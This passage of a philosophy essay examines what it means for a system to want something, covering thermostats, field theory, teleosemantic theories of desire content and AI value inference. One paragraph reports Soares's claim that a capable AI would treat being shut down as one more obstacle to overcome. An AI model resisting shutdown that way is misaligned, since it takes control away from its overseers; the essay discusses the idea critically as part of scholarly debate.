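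One can also accept that the marble has a goal to a very small degree. Nagel rejected this because the term would then apply to nearly every process and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds a better reason, based on systems that malfunction. Suppose the strip in a thermostat warps, so that the heater comes on only at 60°F. The thermostat now holds the house at 60°F as persistently as it used to hold it at 70°F. Its owner would say it was broken, but if a system's goal is whatever state it returns to, the thermostat has acquired a new goal and is working perfectly.

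### A larger thing that guides a smaller one

The biologist Daniel McShea explains persistence and plasticity by the physical layout of a system. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that every goal-directed system consists of a smaller entity moving inside a larger field that directs it. The field leaves the entity enough freedom to stray, then brings it back. For example, a homing torpedo moves within the sound that spreads from a ship, and McShea observes that the sound is present wherever the torpedo wanders. On his account, a large field that already surrounds the entity produces the apparent pull of a future state.

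McShea suggests that human wants work in the same way. Someone who sets out for the post office may stop to pick up the newspaper, take a phone call and make a detour round a closed road, and still get there. On his account, the want is a large and slowly changing field in the brain, and the mechanisms that produce thought and behaviour lie inside it, though he says this is speculation.

McShea also argues that a machine that only performs logical deductions could never want anything. A purely logical being could work out that a charging bear is about to eat it, but it would not follow that it should care. That seems right, but few machines only perform deductions. A thermostat's strip closes a switch without deducing anything about the room, and a computer program can issue commands as well as derive facts. McShea allows that the containing field might be virtual, in which case an ordinary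 computer could simulate behaviour driven by wants, though he suspects that physical containment works better and may need new hardware.

The field theory of goal-directedness is very permissive. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) counts a ball in a bowl as minimally goal-directed, and Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* extends the account to falling rocks.

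A field also does not determine which goal a system has. In one experiment that Babcock and McShea describe, researchers put shields on the heads of dung beetles to block their view of the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while others that could see the Milky Way moved in straight lines away from the dung pile, where rivals might have stolen their dung. Babcock and McShea conclude that the Milky Way directs the beetles. But a beetle could use the same stars equally well to return to the pile, just as a sailor can use them to go north or south. Sea turtles from different beaches swim through the same magnetic field, and each heads for the beach where it hatched. The field lets the animal stay on course, but something in the animal has to determine the course. In the human case, McShea does put the field inside the brain, but then he has to explain what makes one such field a want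 to reach the post office and another a want to go home.

### Success at long tasks

Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This definition does not commit him to any internal structure. *Resources for Chapter 3*, another supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, applies the same idea to AI, and adds that such a system may or may not have anything like human desires or feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, reads it as arguing that AI has no wants of its own but that we can reason about it as though it did. On Soares's definition, there is less of a gap between wanting something and behaving as though one wants it, because by wanting he means only behaving that way robustly enough.

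He argues that anything that succeeds at long and difficult tasks will want things in this sense. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan completely in advance. If a project has 40 stages and each can turn out in three ways, a plan covering every case would have about 12 quintillion branches. A system that reliably finishes such projects must therefore work out what to do as surprises arise. It must also keep returning to the same target, because it would seldom finish what it began if each surprise sent it after something new.

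Yudkowsky and Soares find support for this in evolution. General strategies work against more obstacles than fixed routines do, and even planning far simpler than a human's helps an animal. Otherwise, they say, mice would have kept brains that were as small and used as little energy as a spider's.

Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and the argument is strongest when read that way. It does not show that a system keeps its target after the task ends. One commenter on his essay distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one, since a person can take up many projects without devoting a lifetime to any of them, and a language model may take its goal from its prompt. The argument also does not show which system does the wanting, because a company can finish a ten-year project even if no employee stays longer than two years.

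Soares also warns that a system good at overcoming obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Whether a system would do this depends on which obstacles it can deal with. A chess program reaches checkmate against many different replies, and Soares counts this as a limited kind of wanting. But the program can only steer around legal moves. As another commenter pointed out, it does nothing if someone swaps the pieces or turns over the board.

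### The wasp at her burrow

Many animals steer well in familiar surroundings and badly elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares retell a case from the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A digger wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. While one wasp was inspecting, Fabre moved her cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

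The first wasp corrects for Fabre's interference by bringing the cricket back to the entrance every time. She may want it at the entrance, or she may want it in the burrow and handle the interference badly, or she may be running through a routine and want nothing. Her behaviour in the experiment fits all three interpretations. The second wasp's behaviour makes the burrow a more plausible goal, at least for her, though Yudkowsky and Soares caution that she may just have had a slightly less rigid set of rules.

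They also compare a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. When a road is closed, only the second can find another way home, though both want to get home equally. How widely a system can steer depends on what it knows as well as what it wants, and a test that counts the obstacles a system can get around cannot separate the two. The test has the same problem with a thermostat whose thermometer has stuck at 67°F. The thermostat runs the heater without end, and the room keeps getting hotter. Whether it has failed to reach its goal depends on whether the goal was a certain room temperature or a certain reading.

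### Goals that nobody can reach

For more than twenty years, Thomas Hobbes published attempts to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. When the mathematician John Wallis refuted one, Hobbes produced another. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such construction exists. Hobbes clearly wanted to square the circle, but he could not have succeeded from any starting point. If we say that a system wants a state only when it keeps reaching that state, we wrongly conclude that Hobbes did not want to square the circle.

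Tugby gives a milder example, a homing missile that misses because its target releases decoys. Its goal was still to destroy the target. He thinks a nonexistent target is a worse problem for theories that require negative feedback, because no signal can come from it.

The obvious repair, asking what the system would do if things were different, can give the wrong answer. When a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, we can say that it wants to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But if it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay. The test then implies that the dog never wanted to get out, although it did until the door opened. One could add that the dog would leave under ideal conditions, but Tugby suspects that we can identify those conditions only if we already know what the dog wants. The repair cannot help in Hobbes's case, because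 no conditions would have let him succeed.

Other defenders of cybernetics require the system to contain a representation of its goal. Hobbes had one, of a square he could never draw. The philosopher Adams proposed in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial is such a representation. But the dial's position stands for 70°F because people printed the numbers and connected the dial to the switch, and nobody did that for the wasp.

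## How teleosemantics gives a desire its content

Natural selection, not a designer, shaped the connections between the wasp's nerves and muscles by favouring some over others. Teleosemantics uses this kind of history to explain how a state inside an animal can be about something outside it. On these theories, what a desire is for depends on which past effects of such desires explain why animals still have them, or the mechanisms that form them.

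### Proper functions

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped animals survive and breed, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) calls such an effect a proper function. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type kept being reproduced.

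Because function depends on history, a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. A thing can also have a function that it rarely performs. The eyeblink reflex may go off many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, and nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg.

Larry Wright defined a thing's function more simply, as an effect of its presence that also explains its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that he later accepted. When a man grips an electrified pole, his grip lets the current flow and the current stops him from letting go, but letting the current flow is not the grip's function. Many later theorists therefore require a function to come from a process of selection.

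Proper functions help with two cases that were difficult for the other accounts. A thermostat with a warped strip is broken, even if it persistently holds the room at the wrong temperature, because its makers chose the strip to switch at the right temperature. The ant that climbs a blade of grass behaves as though designed to get eaten, but the climb exists because it helped flukes to breed. No ant left more descendants by being eaten, so nothing that ants inherit from other ants has the function of getting them eaten.

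Livers also have proper functions but no desires, so teleosemantics needs a further condition to distinguish states that are about something from states that only have a function.

### The vervets' alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) uses these calls to set out the theory. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. The content of a call then follows in four steps.

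1. The consumer has some end, which for the moment we can take to be survival.
2. It responds to the signal with a certain behaviour, such as looking up.
3. That behaviour serves the end if a certain condition holds, in this case that an eagle is near.
4. The producer therefore has the function of making the signal when that condition holds, and the condition is what the signal represents.

The eagle call means "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. Suppose that looking up when there is no eagle does a monkey 1 unit of harm, and that failing to look up when an eagle is near does 500. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is better than 1 in 500, so a well-adapted monkey might raise hundreds of false alarms for each real one. The false alarms are wasted effort, and monkeys have the call because of the few occasions when there was an eagle.

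The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. If a vervet's visual system puts its brain into a certain state when an eagle is near, and its motor system responds by making the animal look up, the brain state represents an eagle for the same reason the call does.

Content requires a signal that passes between two mechanisms, each of which evolved to work with the other. Livers do not meet this condition, and neither do hearts. As Mann and Pain (2021) explain in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, a heart has the function of pumping blood, but neither the blood nor the pumping is about anything.

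Some teleosemanticists, including Karen Neander, instead base a signal's content on what its producer evolved to detect. If vervets' eyes evolved to pick out dark shapes overhead, the eagle call might be about dark shapes. Philosophers usually debate this using the example of a frog's visual signal. The dispute matters less for desires, because a desire's content depends mainly on what the desire leads to, not on what triggers it.

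### The result that a desire is for

The theory that defines desire in terms of belief is circular, because the content of beliefs also needs explaining. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, shows why adding a second definition does not solve the problem. We could say that a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the person's desires, and that a desire is for whatever would result from acting on it if the person's beliefs were true. He compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. If someone walks to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes there is tea in the pot, the two definitions would fit her equally well if she wanted coffee and believed there was coffee in the pot.

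Papineau uses selection to fix one of the unknowns, the content of desires. A desire is for the effect that it has the biological purpose of producing, which means that some process of selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced that effect. Once we know what the desires are for, we can work out what the beliefs are about. Selection also distinguishes what someone wants from the desire's other effects. Thirst leads to wet glasses and trips to the bathroom, but it was not selected for producing them.

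Papineau uses the idea of a specific function to argue that thirst is a desire for water rather than for descendants, even though thirst exists because it helped animals to leave descendants. The heart and the lungs both help to get oxygen round the body, but the heart's specific function is to pump. It still performs that function if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Similarly, the specific function of thirst is to get water into the body. Thirst has performed that function even if the stomach then malfunctions and the water does the animal no good.

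He can also imagine creatures whose only goal is to pass on their genes, and who choose each action by working out what best serves that goal. Humans are not like this, since they keep eating chocolate even when they know that it makes them fat and doesn't help them reproduce. Selection gave them short-term goals that usually correlated with having descendants, probably because their ancestors couldn't do the full calculation.

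Millikan's account, which is close to Papineau's, uses function to explain why desires and beliefs have different directions of fit. A representation is directive, as a desire is, if it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. A belief has no such function. My belief that an umbrella is in the closet helps me keep dry only if the umbrella is already there.

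### Dretske on learning, and the case of thirst

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske ties content to what an animal learns in its own lifetime. His theory depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Lockery and Stich (1989) illustrate in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the rising temperature, which explains why the door opened just then. The structuring cause is whatever explains why somebody wired a thermostat to the garage door and not to the furnace. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather.

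Learning can be a structuring cause. Suppose pressing a lever gives a rat food, but only while a light is on. From the start, some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, but it doesn't affect whether the rat presses the lever. After enough rewards, that state makes the rat press. It came to do so because it indicated that the light was on, and Dretske concludes that it now has the function of indicating this and so represents it.

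Desire explains why the connection formed. According to *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993), Dretske holds that a pure desire for a result is a tendency to form such connections when a movement produces that result. For example, if getting food makes the rat repeat its movements, the rat wants food.

Now take a thirsty rat that has learned to press a lever for water.

| Account | What the rat's desire is | Why it is a desire for water |
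|---|---|---|
| Papineau | A state that moves the rat to act | Selection favoured such states because they got water into the body |
| Millikan | A state that guides the mechanisms that use it | These mechanisms evolved because, often enough, they brought about what such states represented |
| Dretske | A tendency to learn | The rat comes to repeat movements that produce water |

The three accounts agree in ordinary cases, but they can disagree in others. Suppose the lever sends water through a tube straight into the rat's stomach, and the rat never learns to press it, although it quickly learns to press a lever that wets its tongue. On Papineau's account, the tube gives the rat what it wants, while on Dretske's, the rat seems to want water on its tongue.

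Dretske's account also has trouble with flexible behaviour. Lockery and Stich describe a man called Fred who goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink. Tomorrow the same desire might lead him to a shop he has never visited. Ludwig objects that if a state gets its content by coming to cause one kind of movement, that content cannot explain why the state later causes a different one. One could reply that learning recruits the state for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on the person's other beliefs and desires, but then simple reinforcement no longer explains how learning does this. Ludwig directs his objection at Dretske's theory of belief, but thinks similar criticisms apply to Dretske's theory of desire.

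Papineau and Millikan handle this better because they identify a desire by its result, which many different movements can produce. They can also appeal to learning, which Papineau counts as a form of selection. On his view, a desire acquired through reward can have a biological purpose without being innate.

### Signals that report and direct at once

A hen that finds food makes a call that brings her chicks running. Millikan argues that the call is both descriptive, because it works only if there is food where the hen is, and directive, because its function is to make the chicks come and eat. She names such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. The call probably makes the chicks run directly, without their first inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat.

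Not everything that moves a system is a signal of this kind. A push sends a marble up the side of a bowl, but the push was not produced for the marble to use. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* discusses red-backed salamanders, which search less for food when they smell certain snakes. The smell is not a signal in this sense, because the snakes gain nothing by revealing their presence. The state it causes inside the salamander does qualify, because one mechanism produces it and another responds to it in a way that keeps salamanders alive. A bacterium's chemical signal would qualify for the same reason if it evolved to steer the bacterium towards sugar.

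Artiga argues that on Millikan's theory every representation is a pushmi-pullyu, both directive and descriptive. A representation must have a consumer that is supposed to produce some effect, which makes the representation directive. There must also be a condition that explains why producing that effect was useful, which makes the representation descriptive. If so, there can be no pure desires, although one attraction of Millikan's idea was that it might explain how such desires arose.

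A natural reply is that a signal directs only if it is tightly connected to particular responses. A human's perception of a tree can lead to any number of actions, so it directs none of them. Artiga rejects this reply, and it seems to explain only how a state could describe without directing, as a belief does. A desire has to direct without describing. Thirst may not be a pure desire, since drinking helps an animal only when it needs water, so thirst may describe a shortage as well as direct the animal to drink. But it is hard to see what shortage a desire to reread *Middlemarch* would describe.

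Separate beliefs and desires are useful because an animal can recombine them. An animal that recognizes 20 kinds of object and has 5 needs would require up to 100 fixed connections to respond suitably to every combination. With separate states, it needs only 25 states and some general way of putting them together. Millikan notes that it must also be able to draw practical inferences, because facts and goals are useful only in combination. In return, it can store information it has no use for yet and keep a goal it does not yet know how to reach.

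This separation can be tested for in animals. *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (Papineau 2004) describes two ways a rat might learn to press a lever when a bell rings. If it has learned only to connect the bell with pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned that pressing produces food, it will press only when it is hungry, and it could learn to pull a chain at the same bell when it is thirsty. In the second rat, the state that registers the bell is not tied to one behaviour, because what the rat does depends on what it wants.

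### Drives and preferences

The philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes drives from preferences in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). A drive, such as thirst, registers a departure from the body's internal balance and often moves the animal through a feeling. A preference represents how the outside world is to be, and an animal can rank its preferences and plan how to satisfy them. Sterelny thinks preferences evolved late, perhaps only in the human lineage.

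Spurrett (2015) sets out the argument for this in *The Natural History of Desire*. Simple signals from the outside world are often unreliable, and other animals exploit them. Some predators, for example, lure fireflies by copying their mates' flashes. An animal that combines several sources of information is harder to fool, so selection would tend to favour something like belief. But deception between parts of the same body brings no advantage, so internal signals of need should be trustworthy. Sterelny therefore asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks when it already has sensations of thirst. A fixed ranking of drives could settle most conflicts between them.

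Papineau doubts that the line is so clear. A drive can be aimed at something outside the body even if an internal mechanism switches it on and off. Hormones regulate the male sex drive, for example, but he thinks its target is to impregnate a female, not to lower a hormone level. That target is doubtful, since it would imply that a man who uses a condom is frustrating his own drive. Elsewhere, Papineau lists sex itself among the things people desire. Even if the target is sex, the example still supports his point that a drive can be aimed at something other than what turns it off.

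Drives can also create new wants. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, it may come to value passing the landmark, and will then learn other behaviour that leads there even when no food follows. Papineau also thinks that preferences involve feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliott, who had lost his emotional reactions to the options in front of him and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without making it.

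Spurrett objects that Sterelny looks for complexity in the wrong place. Even if an animal's internal signals were perfectly clear, the value of things outside it would still vary. An animal can't tell from thirst alone whether a distant river is worth the walk past a lion. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett argues that preferences evolved to represent the expected values of states and actions. This seems to answer Sterelny's question about drinks better than Papineau's criticisms do, because it gives preferences a function that drives cannot easily perform.

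### Desires that are never satisfied

Thomas Hobbes could not have squared the circle under any conditions, so tests of steering failed to identify what he wanted. Millikan, who uses the same desire as an example, accepts that most of our desires may go unsatisfied, that some are impossible to satisfy, and that others, such as a desire for rain tomorrow, are for things the person cannot bring about. None of this counts against her account, because having a function does not mean that it will be performed, and a sperm that dies at once still had the function of fertilizing an egg.

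The account can allow Hobbes's desire to be hopeless only because other desires, in Hobbes and in his ancestors, helped to bring about their own satisfaction. If no desire had ever done so, selection could not have favoured desire-forming mechanisms for this effect.

### Desires that nobody has had before

If a desire gets its content from the past effects of desires of the same type, a new desire seems to be about nothing the first time someone has it. When someone first wanted to visit the Moon, that desire had never brought anyone there, so selection could not have favoured it for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing carrots for horns and half cabbages for breasts. Desires to smoke raise a related problem, since smoking does not help people to leave descendants.

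Millikan replies that a new state can get its function from an old mechanism. A chameleon's skin changes colour to match its surroundings, which hides it from predators. If a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has met before, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that made it has that function. She argues that even a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards can have a proper function in the same way.

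The comparison with the chameleon explains how a new desire can have a function, but not what makes it a desire for one thing rather than another. We know what a new skin pattern is meant to match because the mechanism copies whatever is behind the chameleon. A desire to visit the Moon does not copy anything, so some other rule must connect it with the Moon rather than Mars.

One answer is that desires are made up of concepts, as sentences are made up of words. A person who has never wanted to visit the Moon may have thought about the Moon many times and visited many places. If each concept has its own history, the person can combine them in a new way, and the mechanisms that act on desires can have the general function of bringing about whatever the combination represents. This also explains how a desire to smoke can have its content, because the concepts need not have been useful in that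 combination.

The answer fits Papineau's theory less easily, because he starts with whole desires and derives the content of concepts from them. He could say that basic desires, such as the desire for food, get their content directly from selection, and that people then use the concepts in those desires to build new desires. But he would have to justify treating the two kinds of desire differently. The answer also assumes that the creature's desires have reusable parts. That is plausible for people, but if a simpler animal had a wholly new internal state, there might be no fact about what that state is for.

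### Whether "supposed to" brings in a norm

Teleosemanticists often say that thirst is supposed to get water into the body. This sounds like a claim about what ought to happen, but biology describes only what does happen. A heart that stops, for example, has not broken a rule. If selection doesn't determine what ought to happen, it may seem unable to explain why a belief can be mistaken or a desire unsatisfied.

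The usual reply is that "supposed to" is shorthand for a claim about the past. Thirst is supposed to get water into the body in the sense that animals have thirst because it got water into their ancestors' bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories can agree that this implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A theory of content has to determine only what would satisfy a desire, not whether anyone should satisfy it. A person on a hunger strike, for example, wants food but may be right not to eat.

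Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection can explain why some internal states track things in the world and guide behaviour, but deny that this makes the states true or false. Mann and Pain reply that this would be a good objection if content were just correlation plus a function. Tree rings correlate with the age of trees in general, but that does not make the rings of a particular tree true or false. But on Millikan's theory, the consumer's function determines a rule that matches each signal to a particular state of the world.

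For example, the angle and length of a honeybee's dance direct other bees to a place, and flying there is useful only if there is food. If a dance sends them 800 metres towards the sun and there is no food there, the dance was false. We can say so without knowing how often such dances are right, or even whether any bee has danced at exactly that angle before. For a desire, the rule picks out what would have to come about, rather than what must already be true.

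This reply gives a clear sense in which signals can be wrong and desires unsatisfied, but it does not show that biology is the only possible source of the standard. Papineau points out that some rival theories keep the producers and consumers but leave out selection. They treat it as an everyday fact that a consumer has certain ends, or explain its ends by what keeps it in bodily or psychological balance. These theories avoid the worry about biological norms, but unless they explain what makes something an end, they assume what an account of wanting has to explain.

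## Which state is wanted: the signal, its cause or a distant result

When a fly passes a frog, light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina. The pattern sets off a signal in the brain that triggers the tongue, and the frog swallows the fly. The meal nourishes the frog and improves its chances of leaving descendants. Even if we agree that the frog wants something, what it wants could be almost any link in this chain: the signal, a dark speck, a fly, food or descendants.

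In a frog's ordinary life, the dark specks it catches are mostly food, so we can't tell which of the two it wants by watching it hunt. An experimenter can separate them by moving a dark, inedible pellet past the frog. Catching the pellet would give the frog what it wanted if it wanted dark specks, but not if it wanted food.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes horizontal from vertical indeterminacy. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns which link in the causal chain a signal is about, such as the light on the retina or the fly that reflected it. Vertical indeterminacy concerns which property of a single link the signal is about. A fly is small, dark, nutritious and an insect, and the signal might be about any of these properties.

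According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers have discussed signals that report, as beliefs do, much more often than signals that direct action. The frog's signal does both, so an account of what it reports suggests what the frog wants. If the signal means that there is food in a certain place, the snap is presumably for getting the food.

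### What the frog is after

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog wants flies or small, dark, moving specks. If every fly where the frog's ancestors lived was such a speck, and every such speck was a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at specks were equally good for those ancestors, and we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual reply, which is that selection depends on causes. Hearts were selected because they pump, not because they thump, although they have always done both. Two effects can therefore always occur together without both being functions. This doesn't help with the frog, because the look of the flies and their food value both contributed to selection. Detecting specks was useful only because the specks were food, and the frogs would have missed the food if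 it had not looked like specks.

Teleosemantics therefore needs a further rule to determine what a signal is about. Karen Neander bases hers on the signal's producer, in this case the frog's eyes. The eyes do not respond to nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, so on her theory the signal is about those things. Millikan bases hers on the signal's consumer, the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, which it could do only when there was food where the frog snapped, so on her theory the signal is about frog food.

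On Neander's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Frogs can still make mistakes, since one with damage to part of its brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

Millikan's rule excludes the light on the retina, because light does not feed a frog. But the rule may include too much, since snapping did the frog's ancestors no good if there was no oxygen in the air, if a crow was standing by or if the fly carried a disease. One repair is to count only conditions that usually hold when the signal occurs and not when it is absent. This excludes the presence of oxygen and should exclude the absence of crows, since both are usual whatever the frog sees. It does not exclude the fly's being healthy, because healthy food is more often present when the signal occurs. Millikan answers that no pattern on the retina carries the information that a fly is healthy,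 so the visual system cannot have the function of signalling it. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on what the producer can detect, much as Neander's theory does.

Artiga's own solution is to take the properties that explain the consumer's past success and pick the one that best explains why the others occur together. Cystic fibrosis, for example, explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and low fertility, and neither of these explains the other. Similarly, being a fly explains why a thing is both small and nutritious. If frogs had eaten only flies, the signal would be about flies. This is plausible as an account of what the signal reports, but less plausible as an account of what the frog wants. On this account, a frog that swallowed an equally nutritious beetle would have failed to get what it wanted, though it is hard to see what it would have missed.

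Under the as-if design criterion, the goal we attribute to a frog depends on how much of the frog we consider. The eye and the tongue fit the goal of catching specks at least as well as the goal of getting food. If we include the stomach, getting food fits better, since a device for catching specks would not need to digest them. If we also include the ovaries, the goal of leaving descendants explains even more of the frog.

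### The bacterium and its magnet

Some marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north slopes down into the Earth, so a bacterium that follows it swims down to mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up into water with enough oxygen to kill them.

Fred Dretske hoped to find a simple natural case of error in the bacterium that follows a bar magnet. The magnet seems to fool the bacterium, and it does if the bacterium's signal is about oxygen-poor mud. But the signal might instead be about the direction of the surrounding magnetic field. In that case the signal is accurate, even though following it kills the bacterium.

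A second sensor would not remove the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the bacterium could also find the mud by its dimness, its signal might be about the mud or about "north or dim". Dretske proposed that a signal is about the distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby stimuli would cover every way of detecting it. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning. The proposal also implies that inborn senses can never be wrong, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

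On Millikan's theory, the signal is about the way to safety. The bacterium turns in response to north, not oxygen, but according to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the magnets serve the organism by moving it away from oxygen-rich water. On Neander's theory, the signal is about north, because nothing in the mechanism responds to oxygen. She adds that when an animal responds to a distant cause by responding to a nearer one, its signal is about the distant cause. The bacterium responds to the Earth's magnetic field by responding to the field around it. So if her theory covers so simple a creature, the signal is about the Earth's north, and a bar magnet makes it wrong about north, not about oxygen.

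The magnet's pull on a bacterium may not be a signal. It turns the cell much as the Earth's field turns a compass needle, so it is hard to find separate mechanisms that produce and use a message. But the problem of whether a state represents a signal or its cause also arises in human vision. When you see a chair across the room, you see a solid object rather than a pattern of light, or you would not try to sit on it. A theory of content has to explain why you see the object.

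As-if design suggests that the bacterium's goal is to reach oxygen-poor mud. An engineer who built such a cell for the southern hemisphere, where the magnetic field points upward as well as north, would reverse the magnet. We could predict this from the goal of avoiding oxygen but not from the goal of swimming north. A test of steering suggests that the goal is to swim north, at least if the magnet is the bacterium's only guide, because the bacterium then does not correct its course as the oxygen rises.

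Paul Pietroski imagined creatures, the kimu, in a similar position but with richer minds. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski thinks that the kimu want to see red. On Millikan's theory, the state that draws them uphill is about the absence of snorf there. Millikan accepts this, and Carolyn Price defends it, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

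It is a better reason, but it may not be the kimu's reason. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. This example alone does not settle the matter, since a hungry person will reach for a wax apple without wanting wax. But she stops reaching once she has bitten it, whereas the kimu might not recognize a snorf standing in front of them and so have no way to discover this kind of mistake. The presence of snorf affects what the kimu do only through their response to red, which seems a good reason to side with Pietroski.

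### The thermostat

In a thermostat, the chain runs from the bend of a metal strip, through the air touching the strip, to the temperature of the room and the comfort of the people in it. The thermostat's functions come from its makers, not natural selection, but some teleosemantic theories, such as Nicholas Shea's, allow for such functions.

The heater consumes the signal, and its job is to warm the room. Running it is useful only when the room is cold, so on a consumer-based theory the signal is about the room. The strip responds directly only to the air that touches it. But its makers chose it because, by responding to that air, it responds to the room, so Neander's rule about distant causes also seems to imply that the signal is about the room.

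As-if design also supports the view that the thermostat's goal is a certain room temperature. Installers keep thermostats away from radiators and sunny windows, which would be pointless if only the reading mattered. Comfort explains why people set the dial to 70°F and not 40°F, but the thermostat works the same way when everyone has gone out, so comfort predicts little else about it.

| Case | Goal, on as-if design | What the signal is about, by its producer | What the signal is about, by its consumer |
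|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Food, if we include the stomach | Something small, dark and moving | Frog food |
| Bacterium | Being in oxygen-poor water | Magnetic north | The way to oxygen-poor water |
| Thermostat | A room at 70°F | The air at the strip, or the room | The room |

The theories apply different rules to the same history of selection or manufacture; they don't disagree about the facts of that history. The philosopher Karl Bergman accepts that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate and compares this to vagueness. He thinks the indeterminacy explains why experts still disagree about the frog, and that there are good reasons not to expect the same in human beliefs and desires. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, allows that there is often no precise answer to what selection favoured a trait for, but argues that such gaps are local. She also warns against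 confusing a lack of evidence about the past with a past that was itself indeterminate. Her point about local gaps seems right for the frog, since we may be unable to say whether it wants specks or food, but nobody proposes that it wants shade.

### Whether simple systems want only their own readings

Perhaps a simple system wants only its own signal. June Ku defended a view like this in the comments on Ku's post *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). The talk describes how an AI with unlimited computing power might work out a person's beliefs and values from a complete causal model of the brain. The AI first looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's causal structure and compresses its behaviour well, while interpreting the person as charitably as possible. It then assigns content to the parts of the procedure, starting with sense data that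 refer only to their own occurrence and building everything else from logical and causal combinations of these data.

Charlie Steiner replied that desires are about the real world and depend on how a brain interacts with it. His example was a thermostat in which a metal spring opens or closes a switch. We cannot say what its goal is, even approximately, until we know whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. We would have to trace the connections of two such thermostats to say whether their goals conflicted.

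The same goes for people, Steiner argued. If a superintelligent AI first met a human with a wire stimulating the pleasure centres of the brain, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. It might instead conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies if it first met them in their ancestral environment, even though the brains would be basically the same.

Ku answered that "the simplest intentional systems just refer to their own sensory states". People can refer to things outside themselves, but this depends on how they reason. On Ku's view, a thought is about the cause of several sensory states, rather than the states themselves, if reading it that way better explains the person's brain and behaviour. Ku applied this to desires as well as beliefs. Steiner agreed, but asked for whom the explanation had to be better, since someone who could predict every particle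 in a brain would need neither explanation.

Ku's condition resembles, and improves on, Dretske's idea that a creature needs many ways to detect the same distant thing. Someone can recognize a chair by sight, by touch or by the scrape of its legs on the floor. It is shorter to say that her thought is about the chair than to list all these sensations, even if the list is complete. We have no such reason to look beyond the signal in a bacterium with only one magnet.

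However, Ku's answer does not avoid Steiner's difficulty for the thermostat. Suppose the switch closes when the strip cools to 70°F. If the switch runs a heater, the thermostat brings its own reading back up. If it runs an air conditioner, the reading falls further and the switch stays closed. So even if the thermostat's goal concerns only its own reading, we cannot tell which reading it works towards without checking what the switch controls. Unlike a thermostat, a more complex system might contain predictions of what its outputs will do, and we might then find its goal by looking inside.

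### Nesov's test

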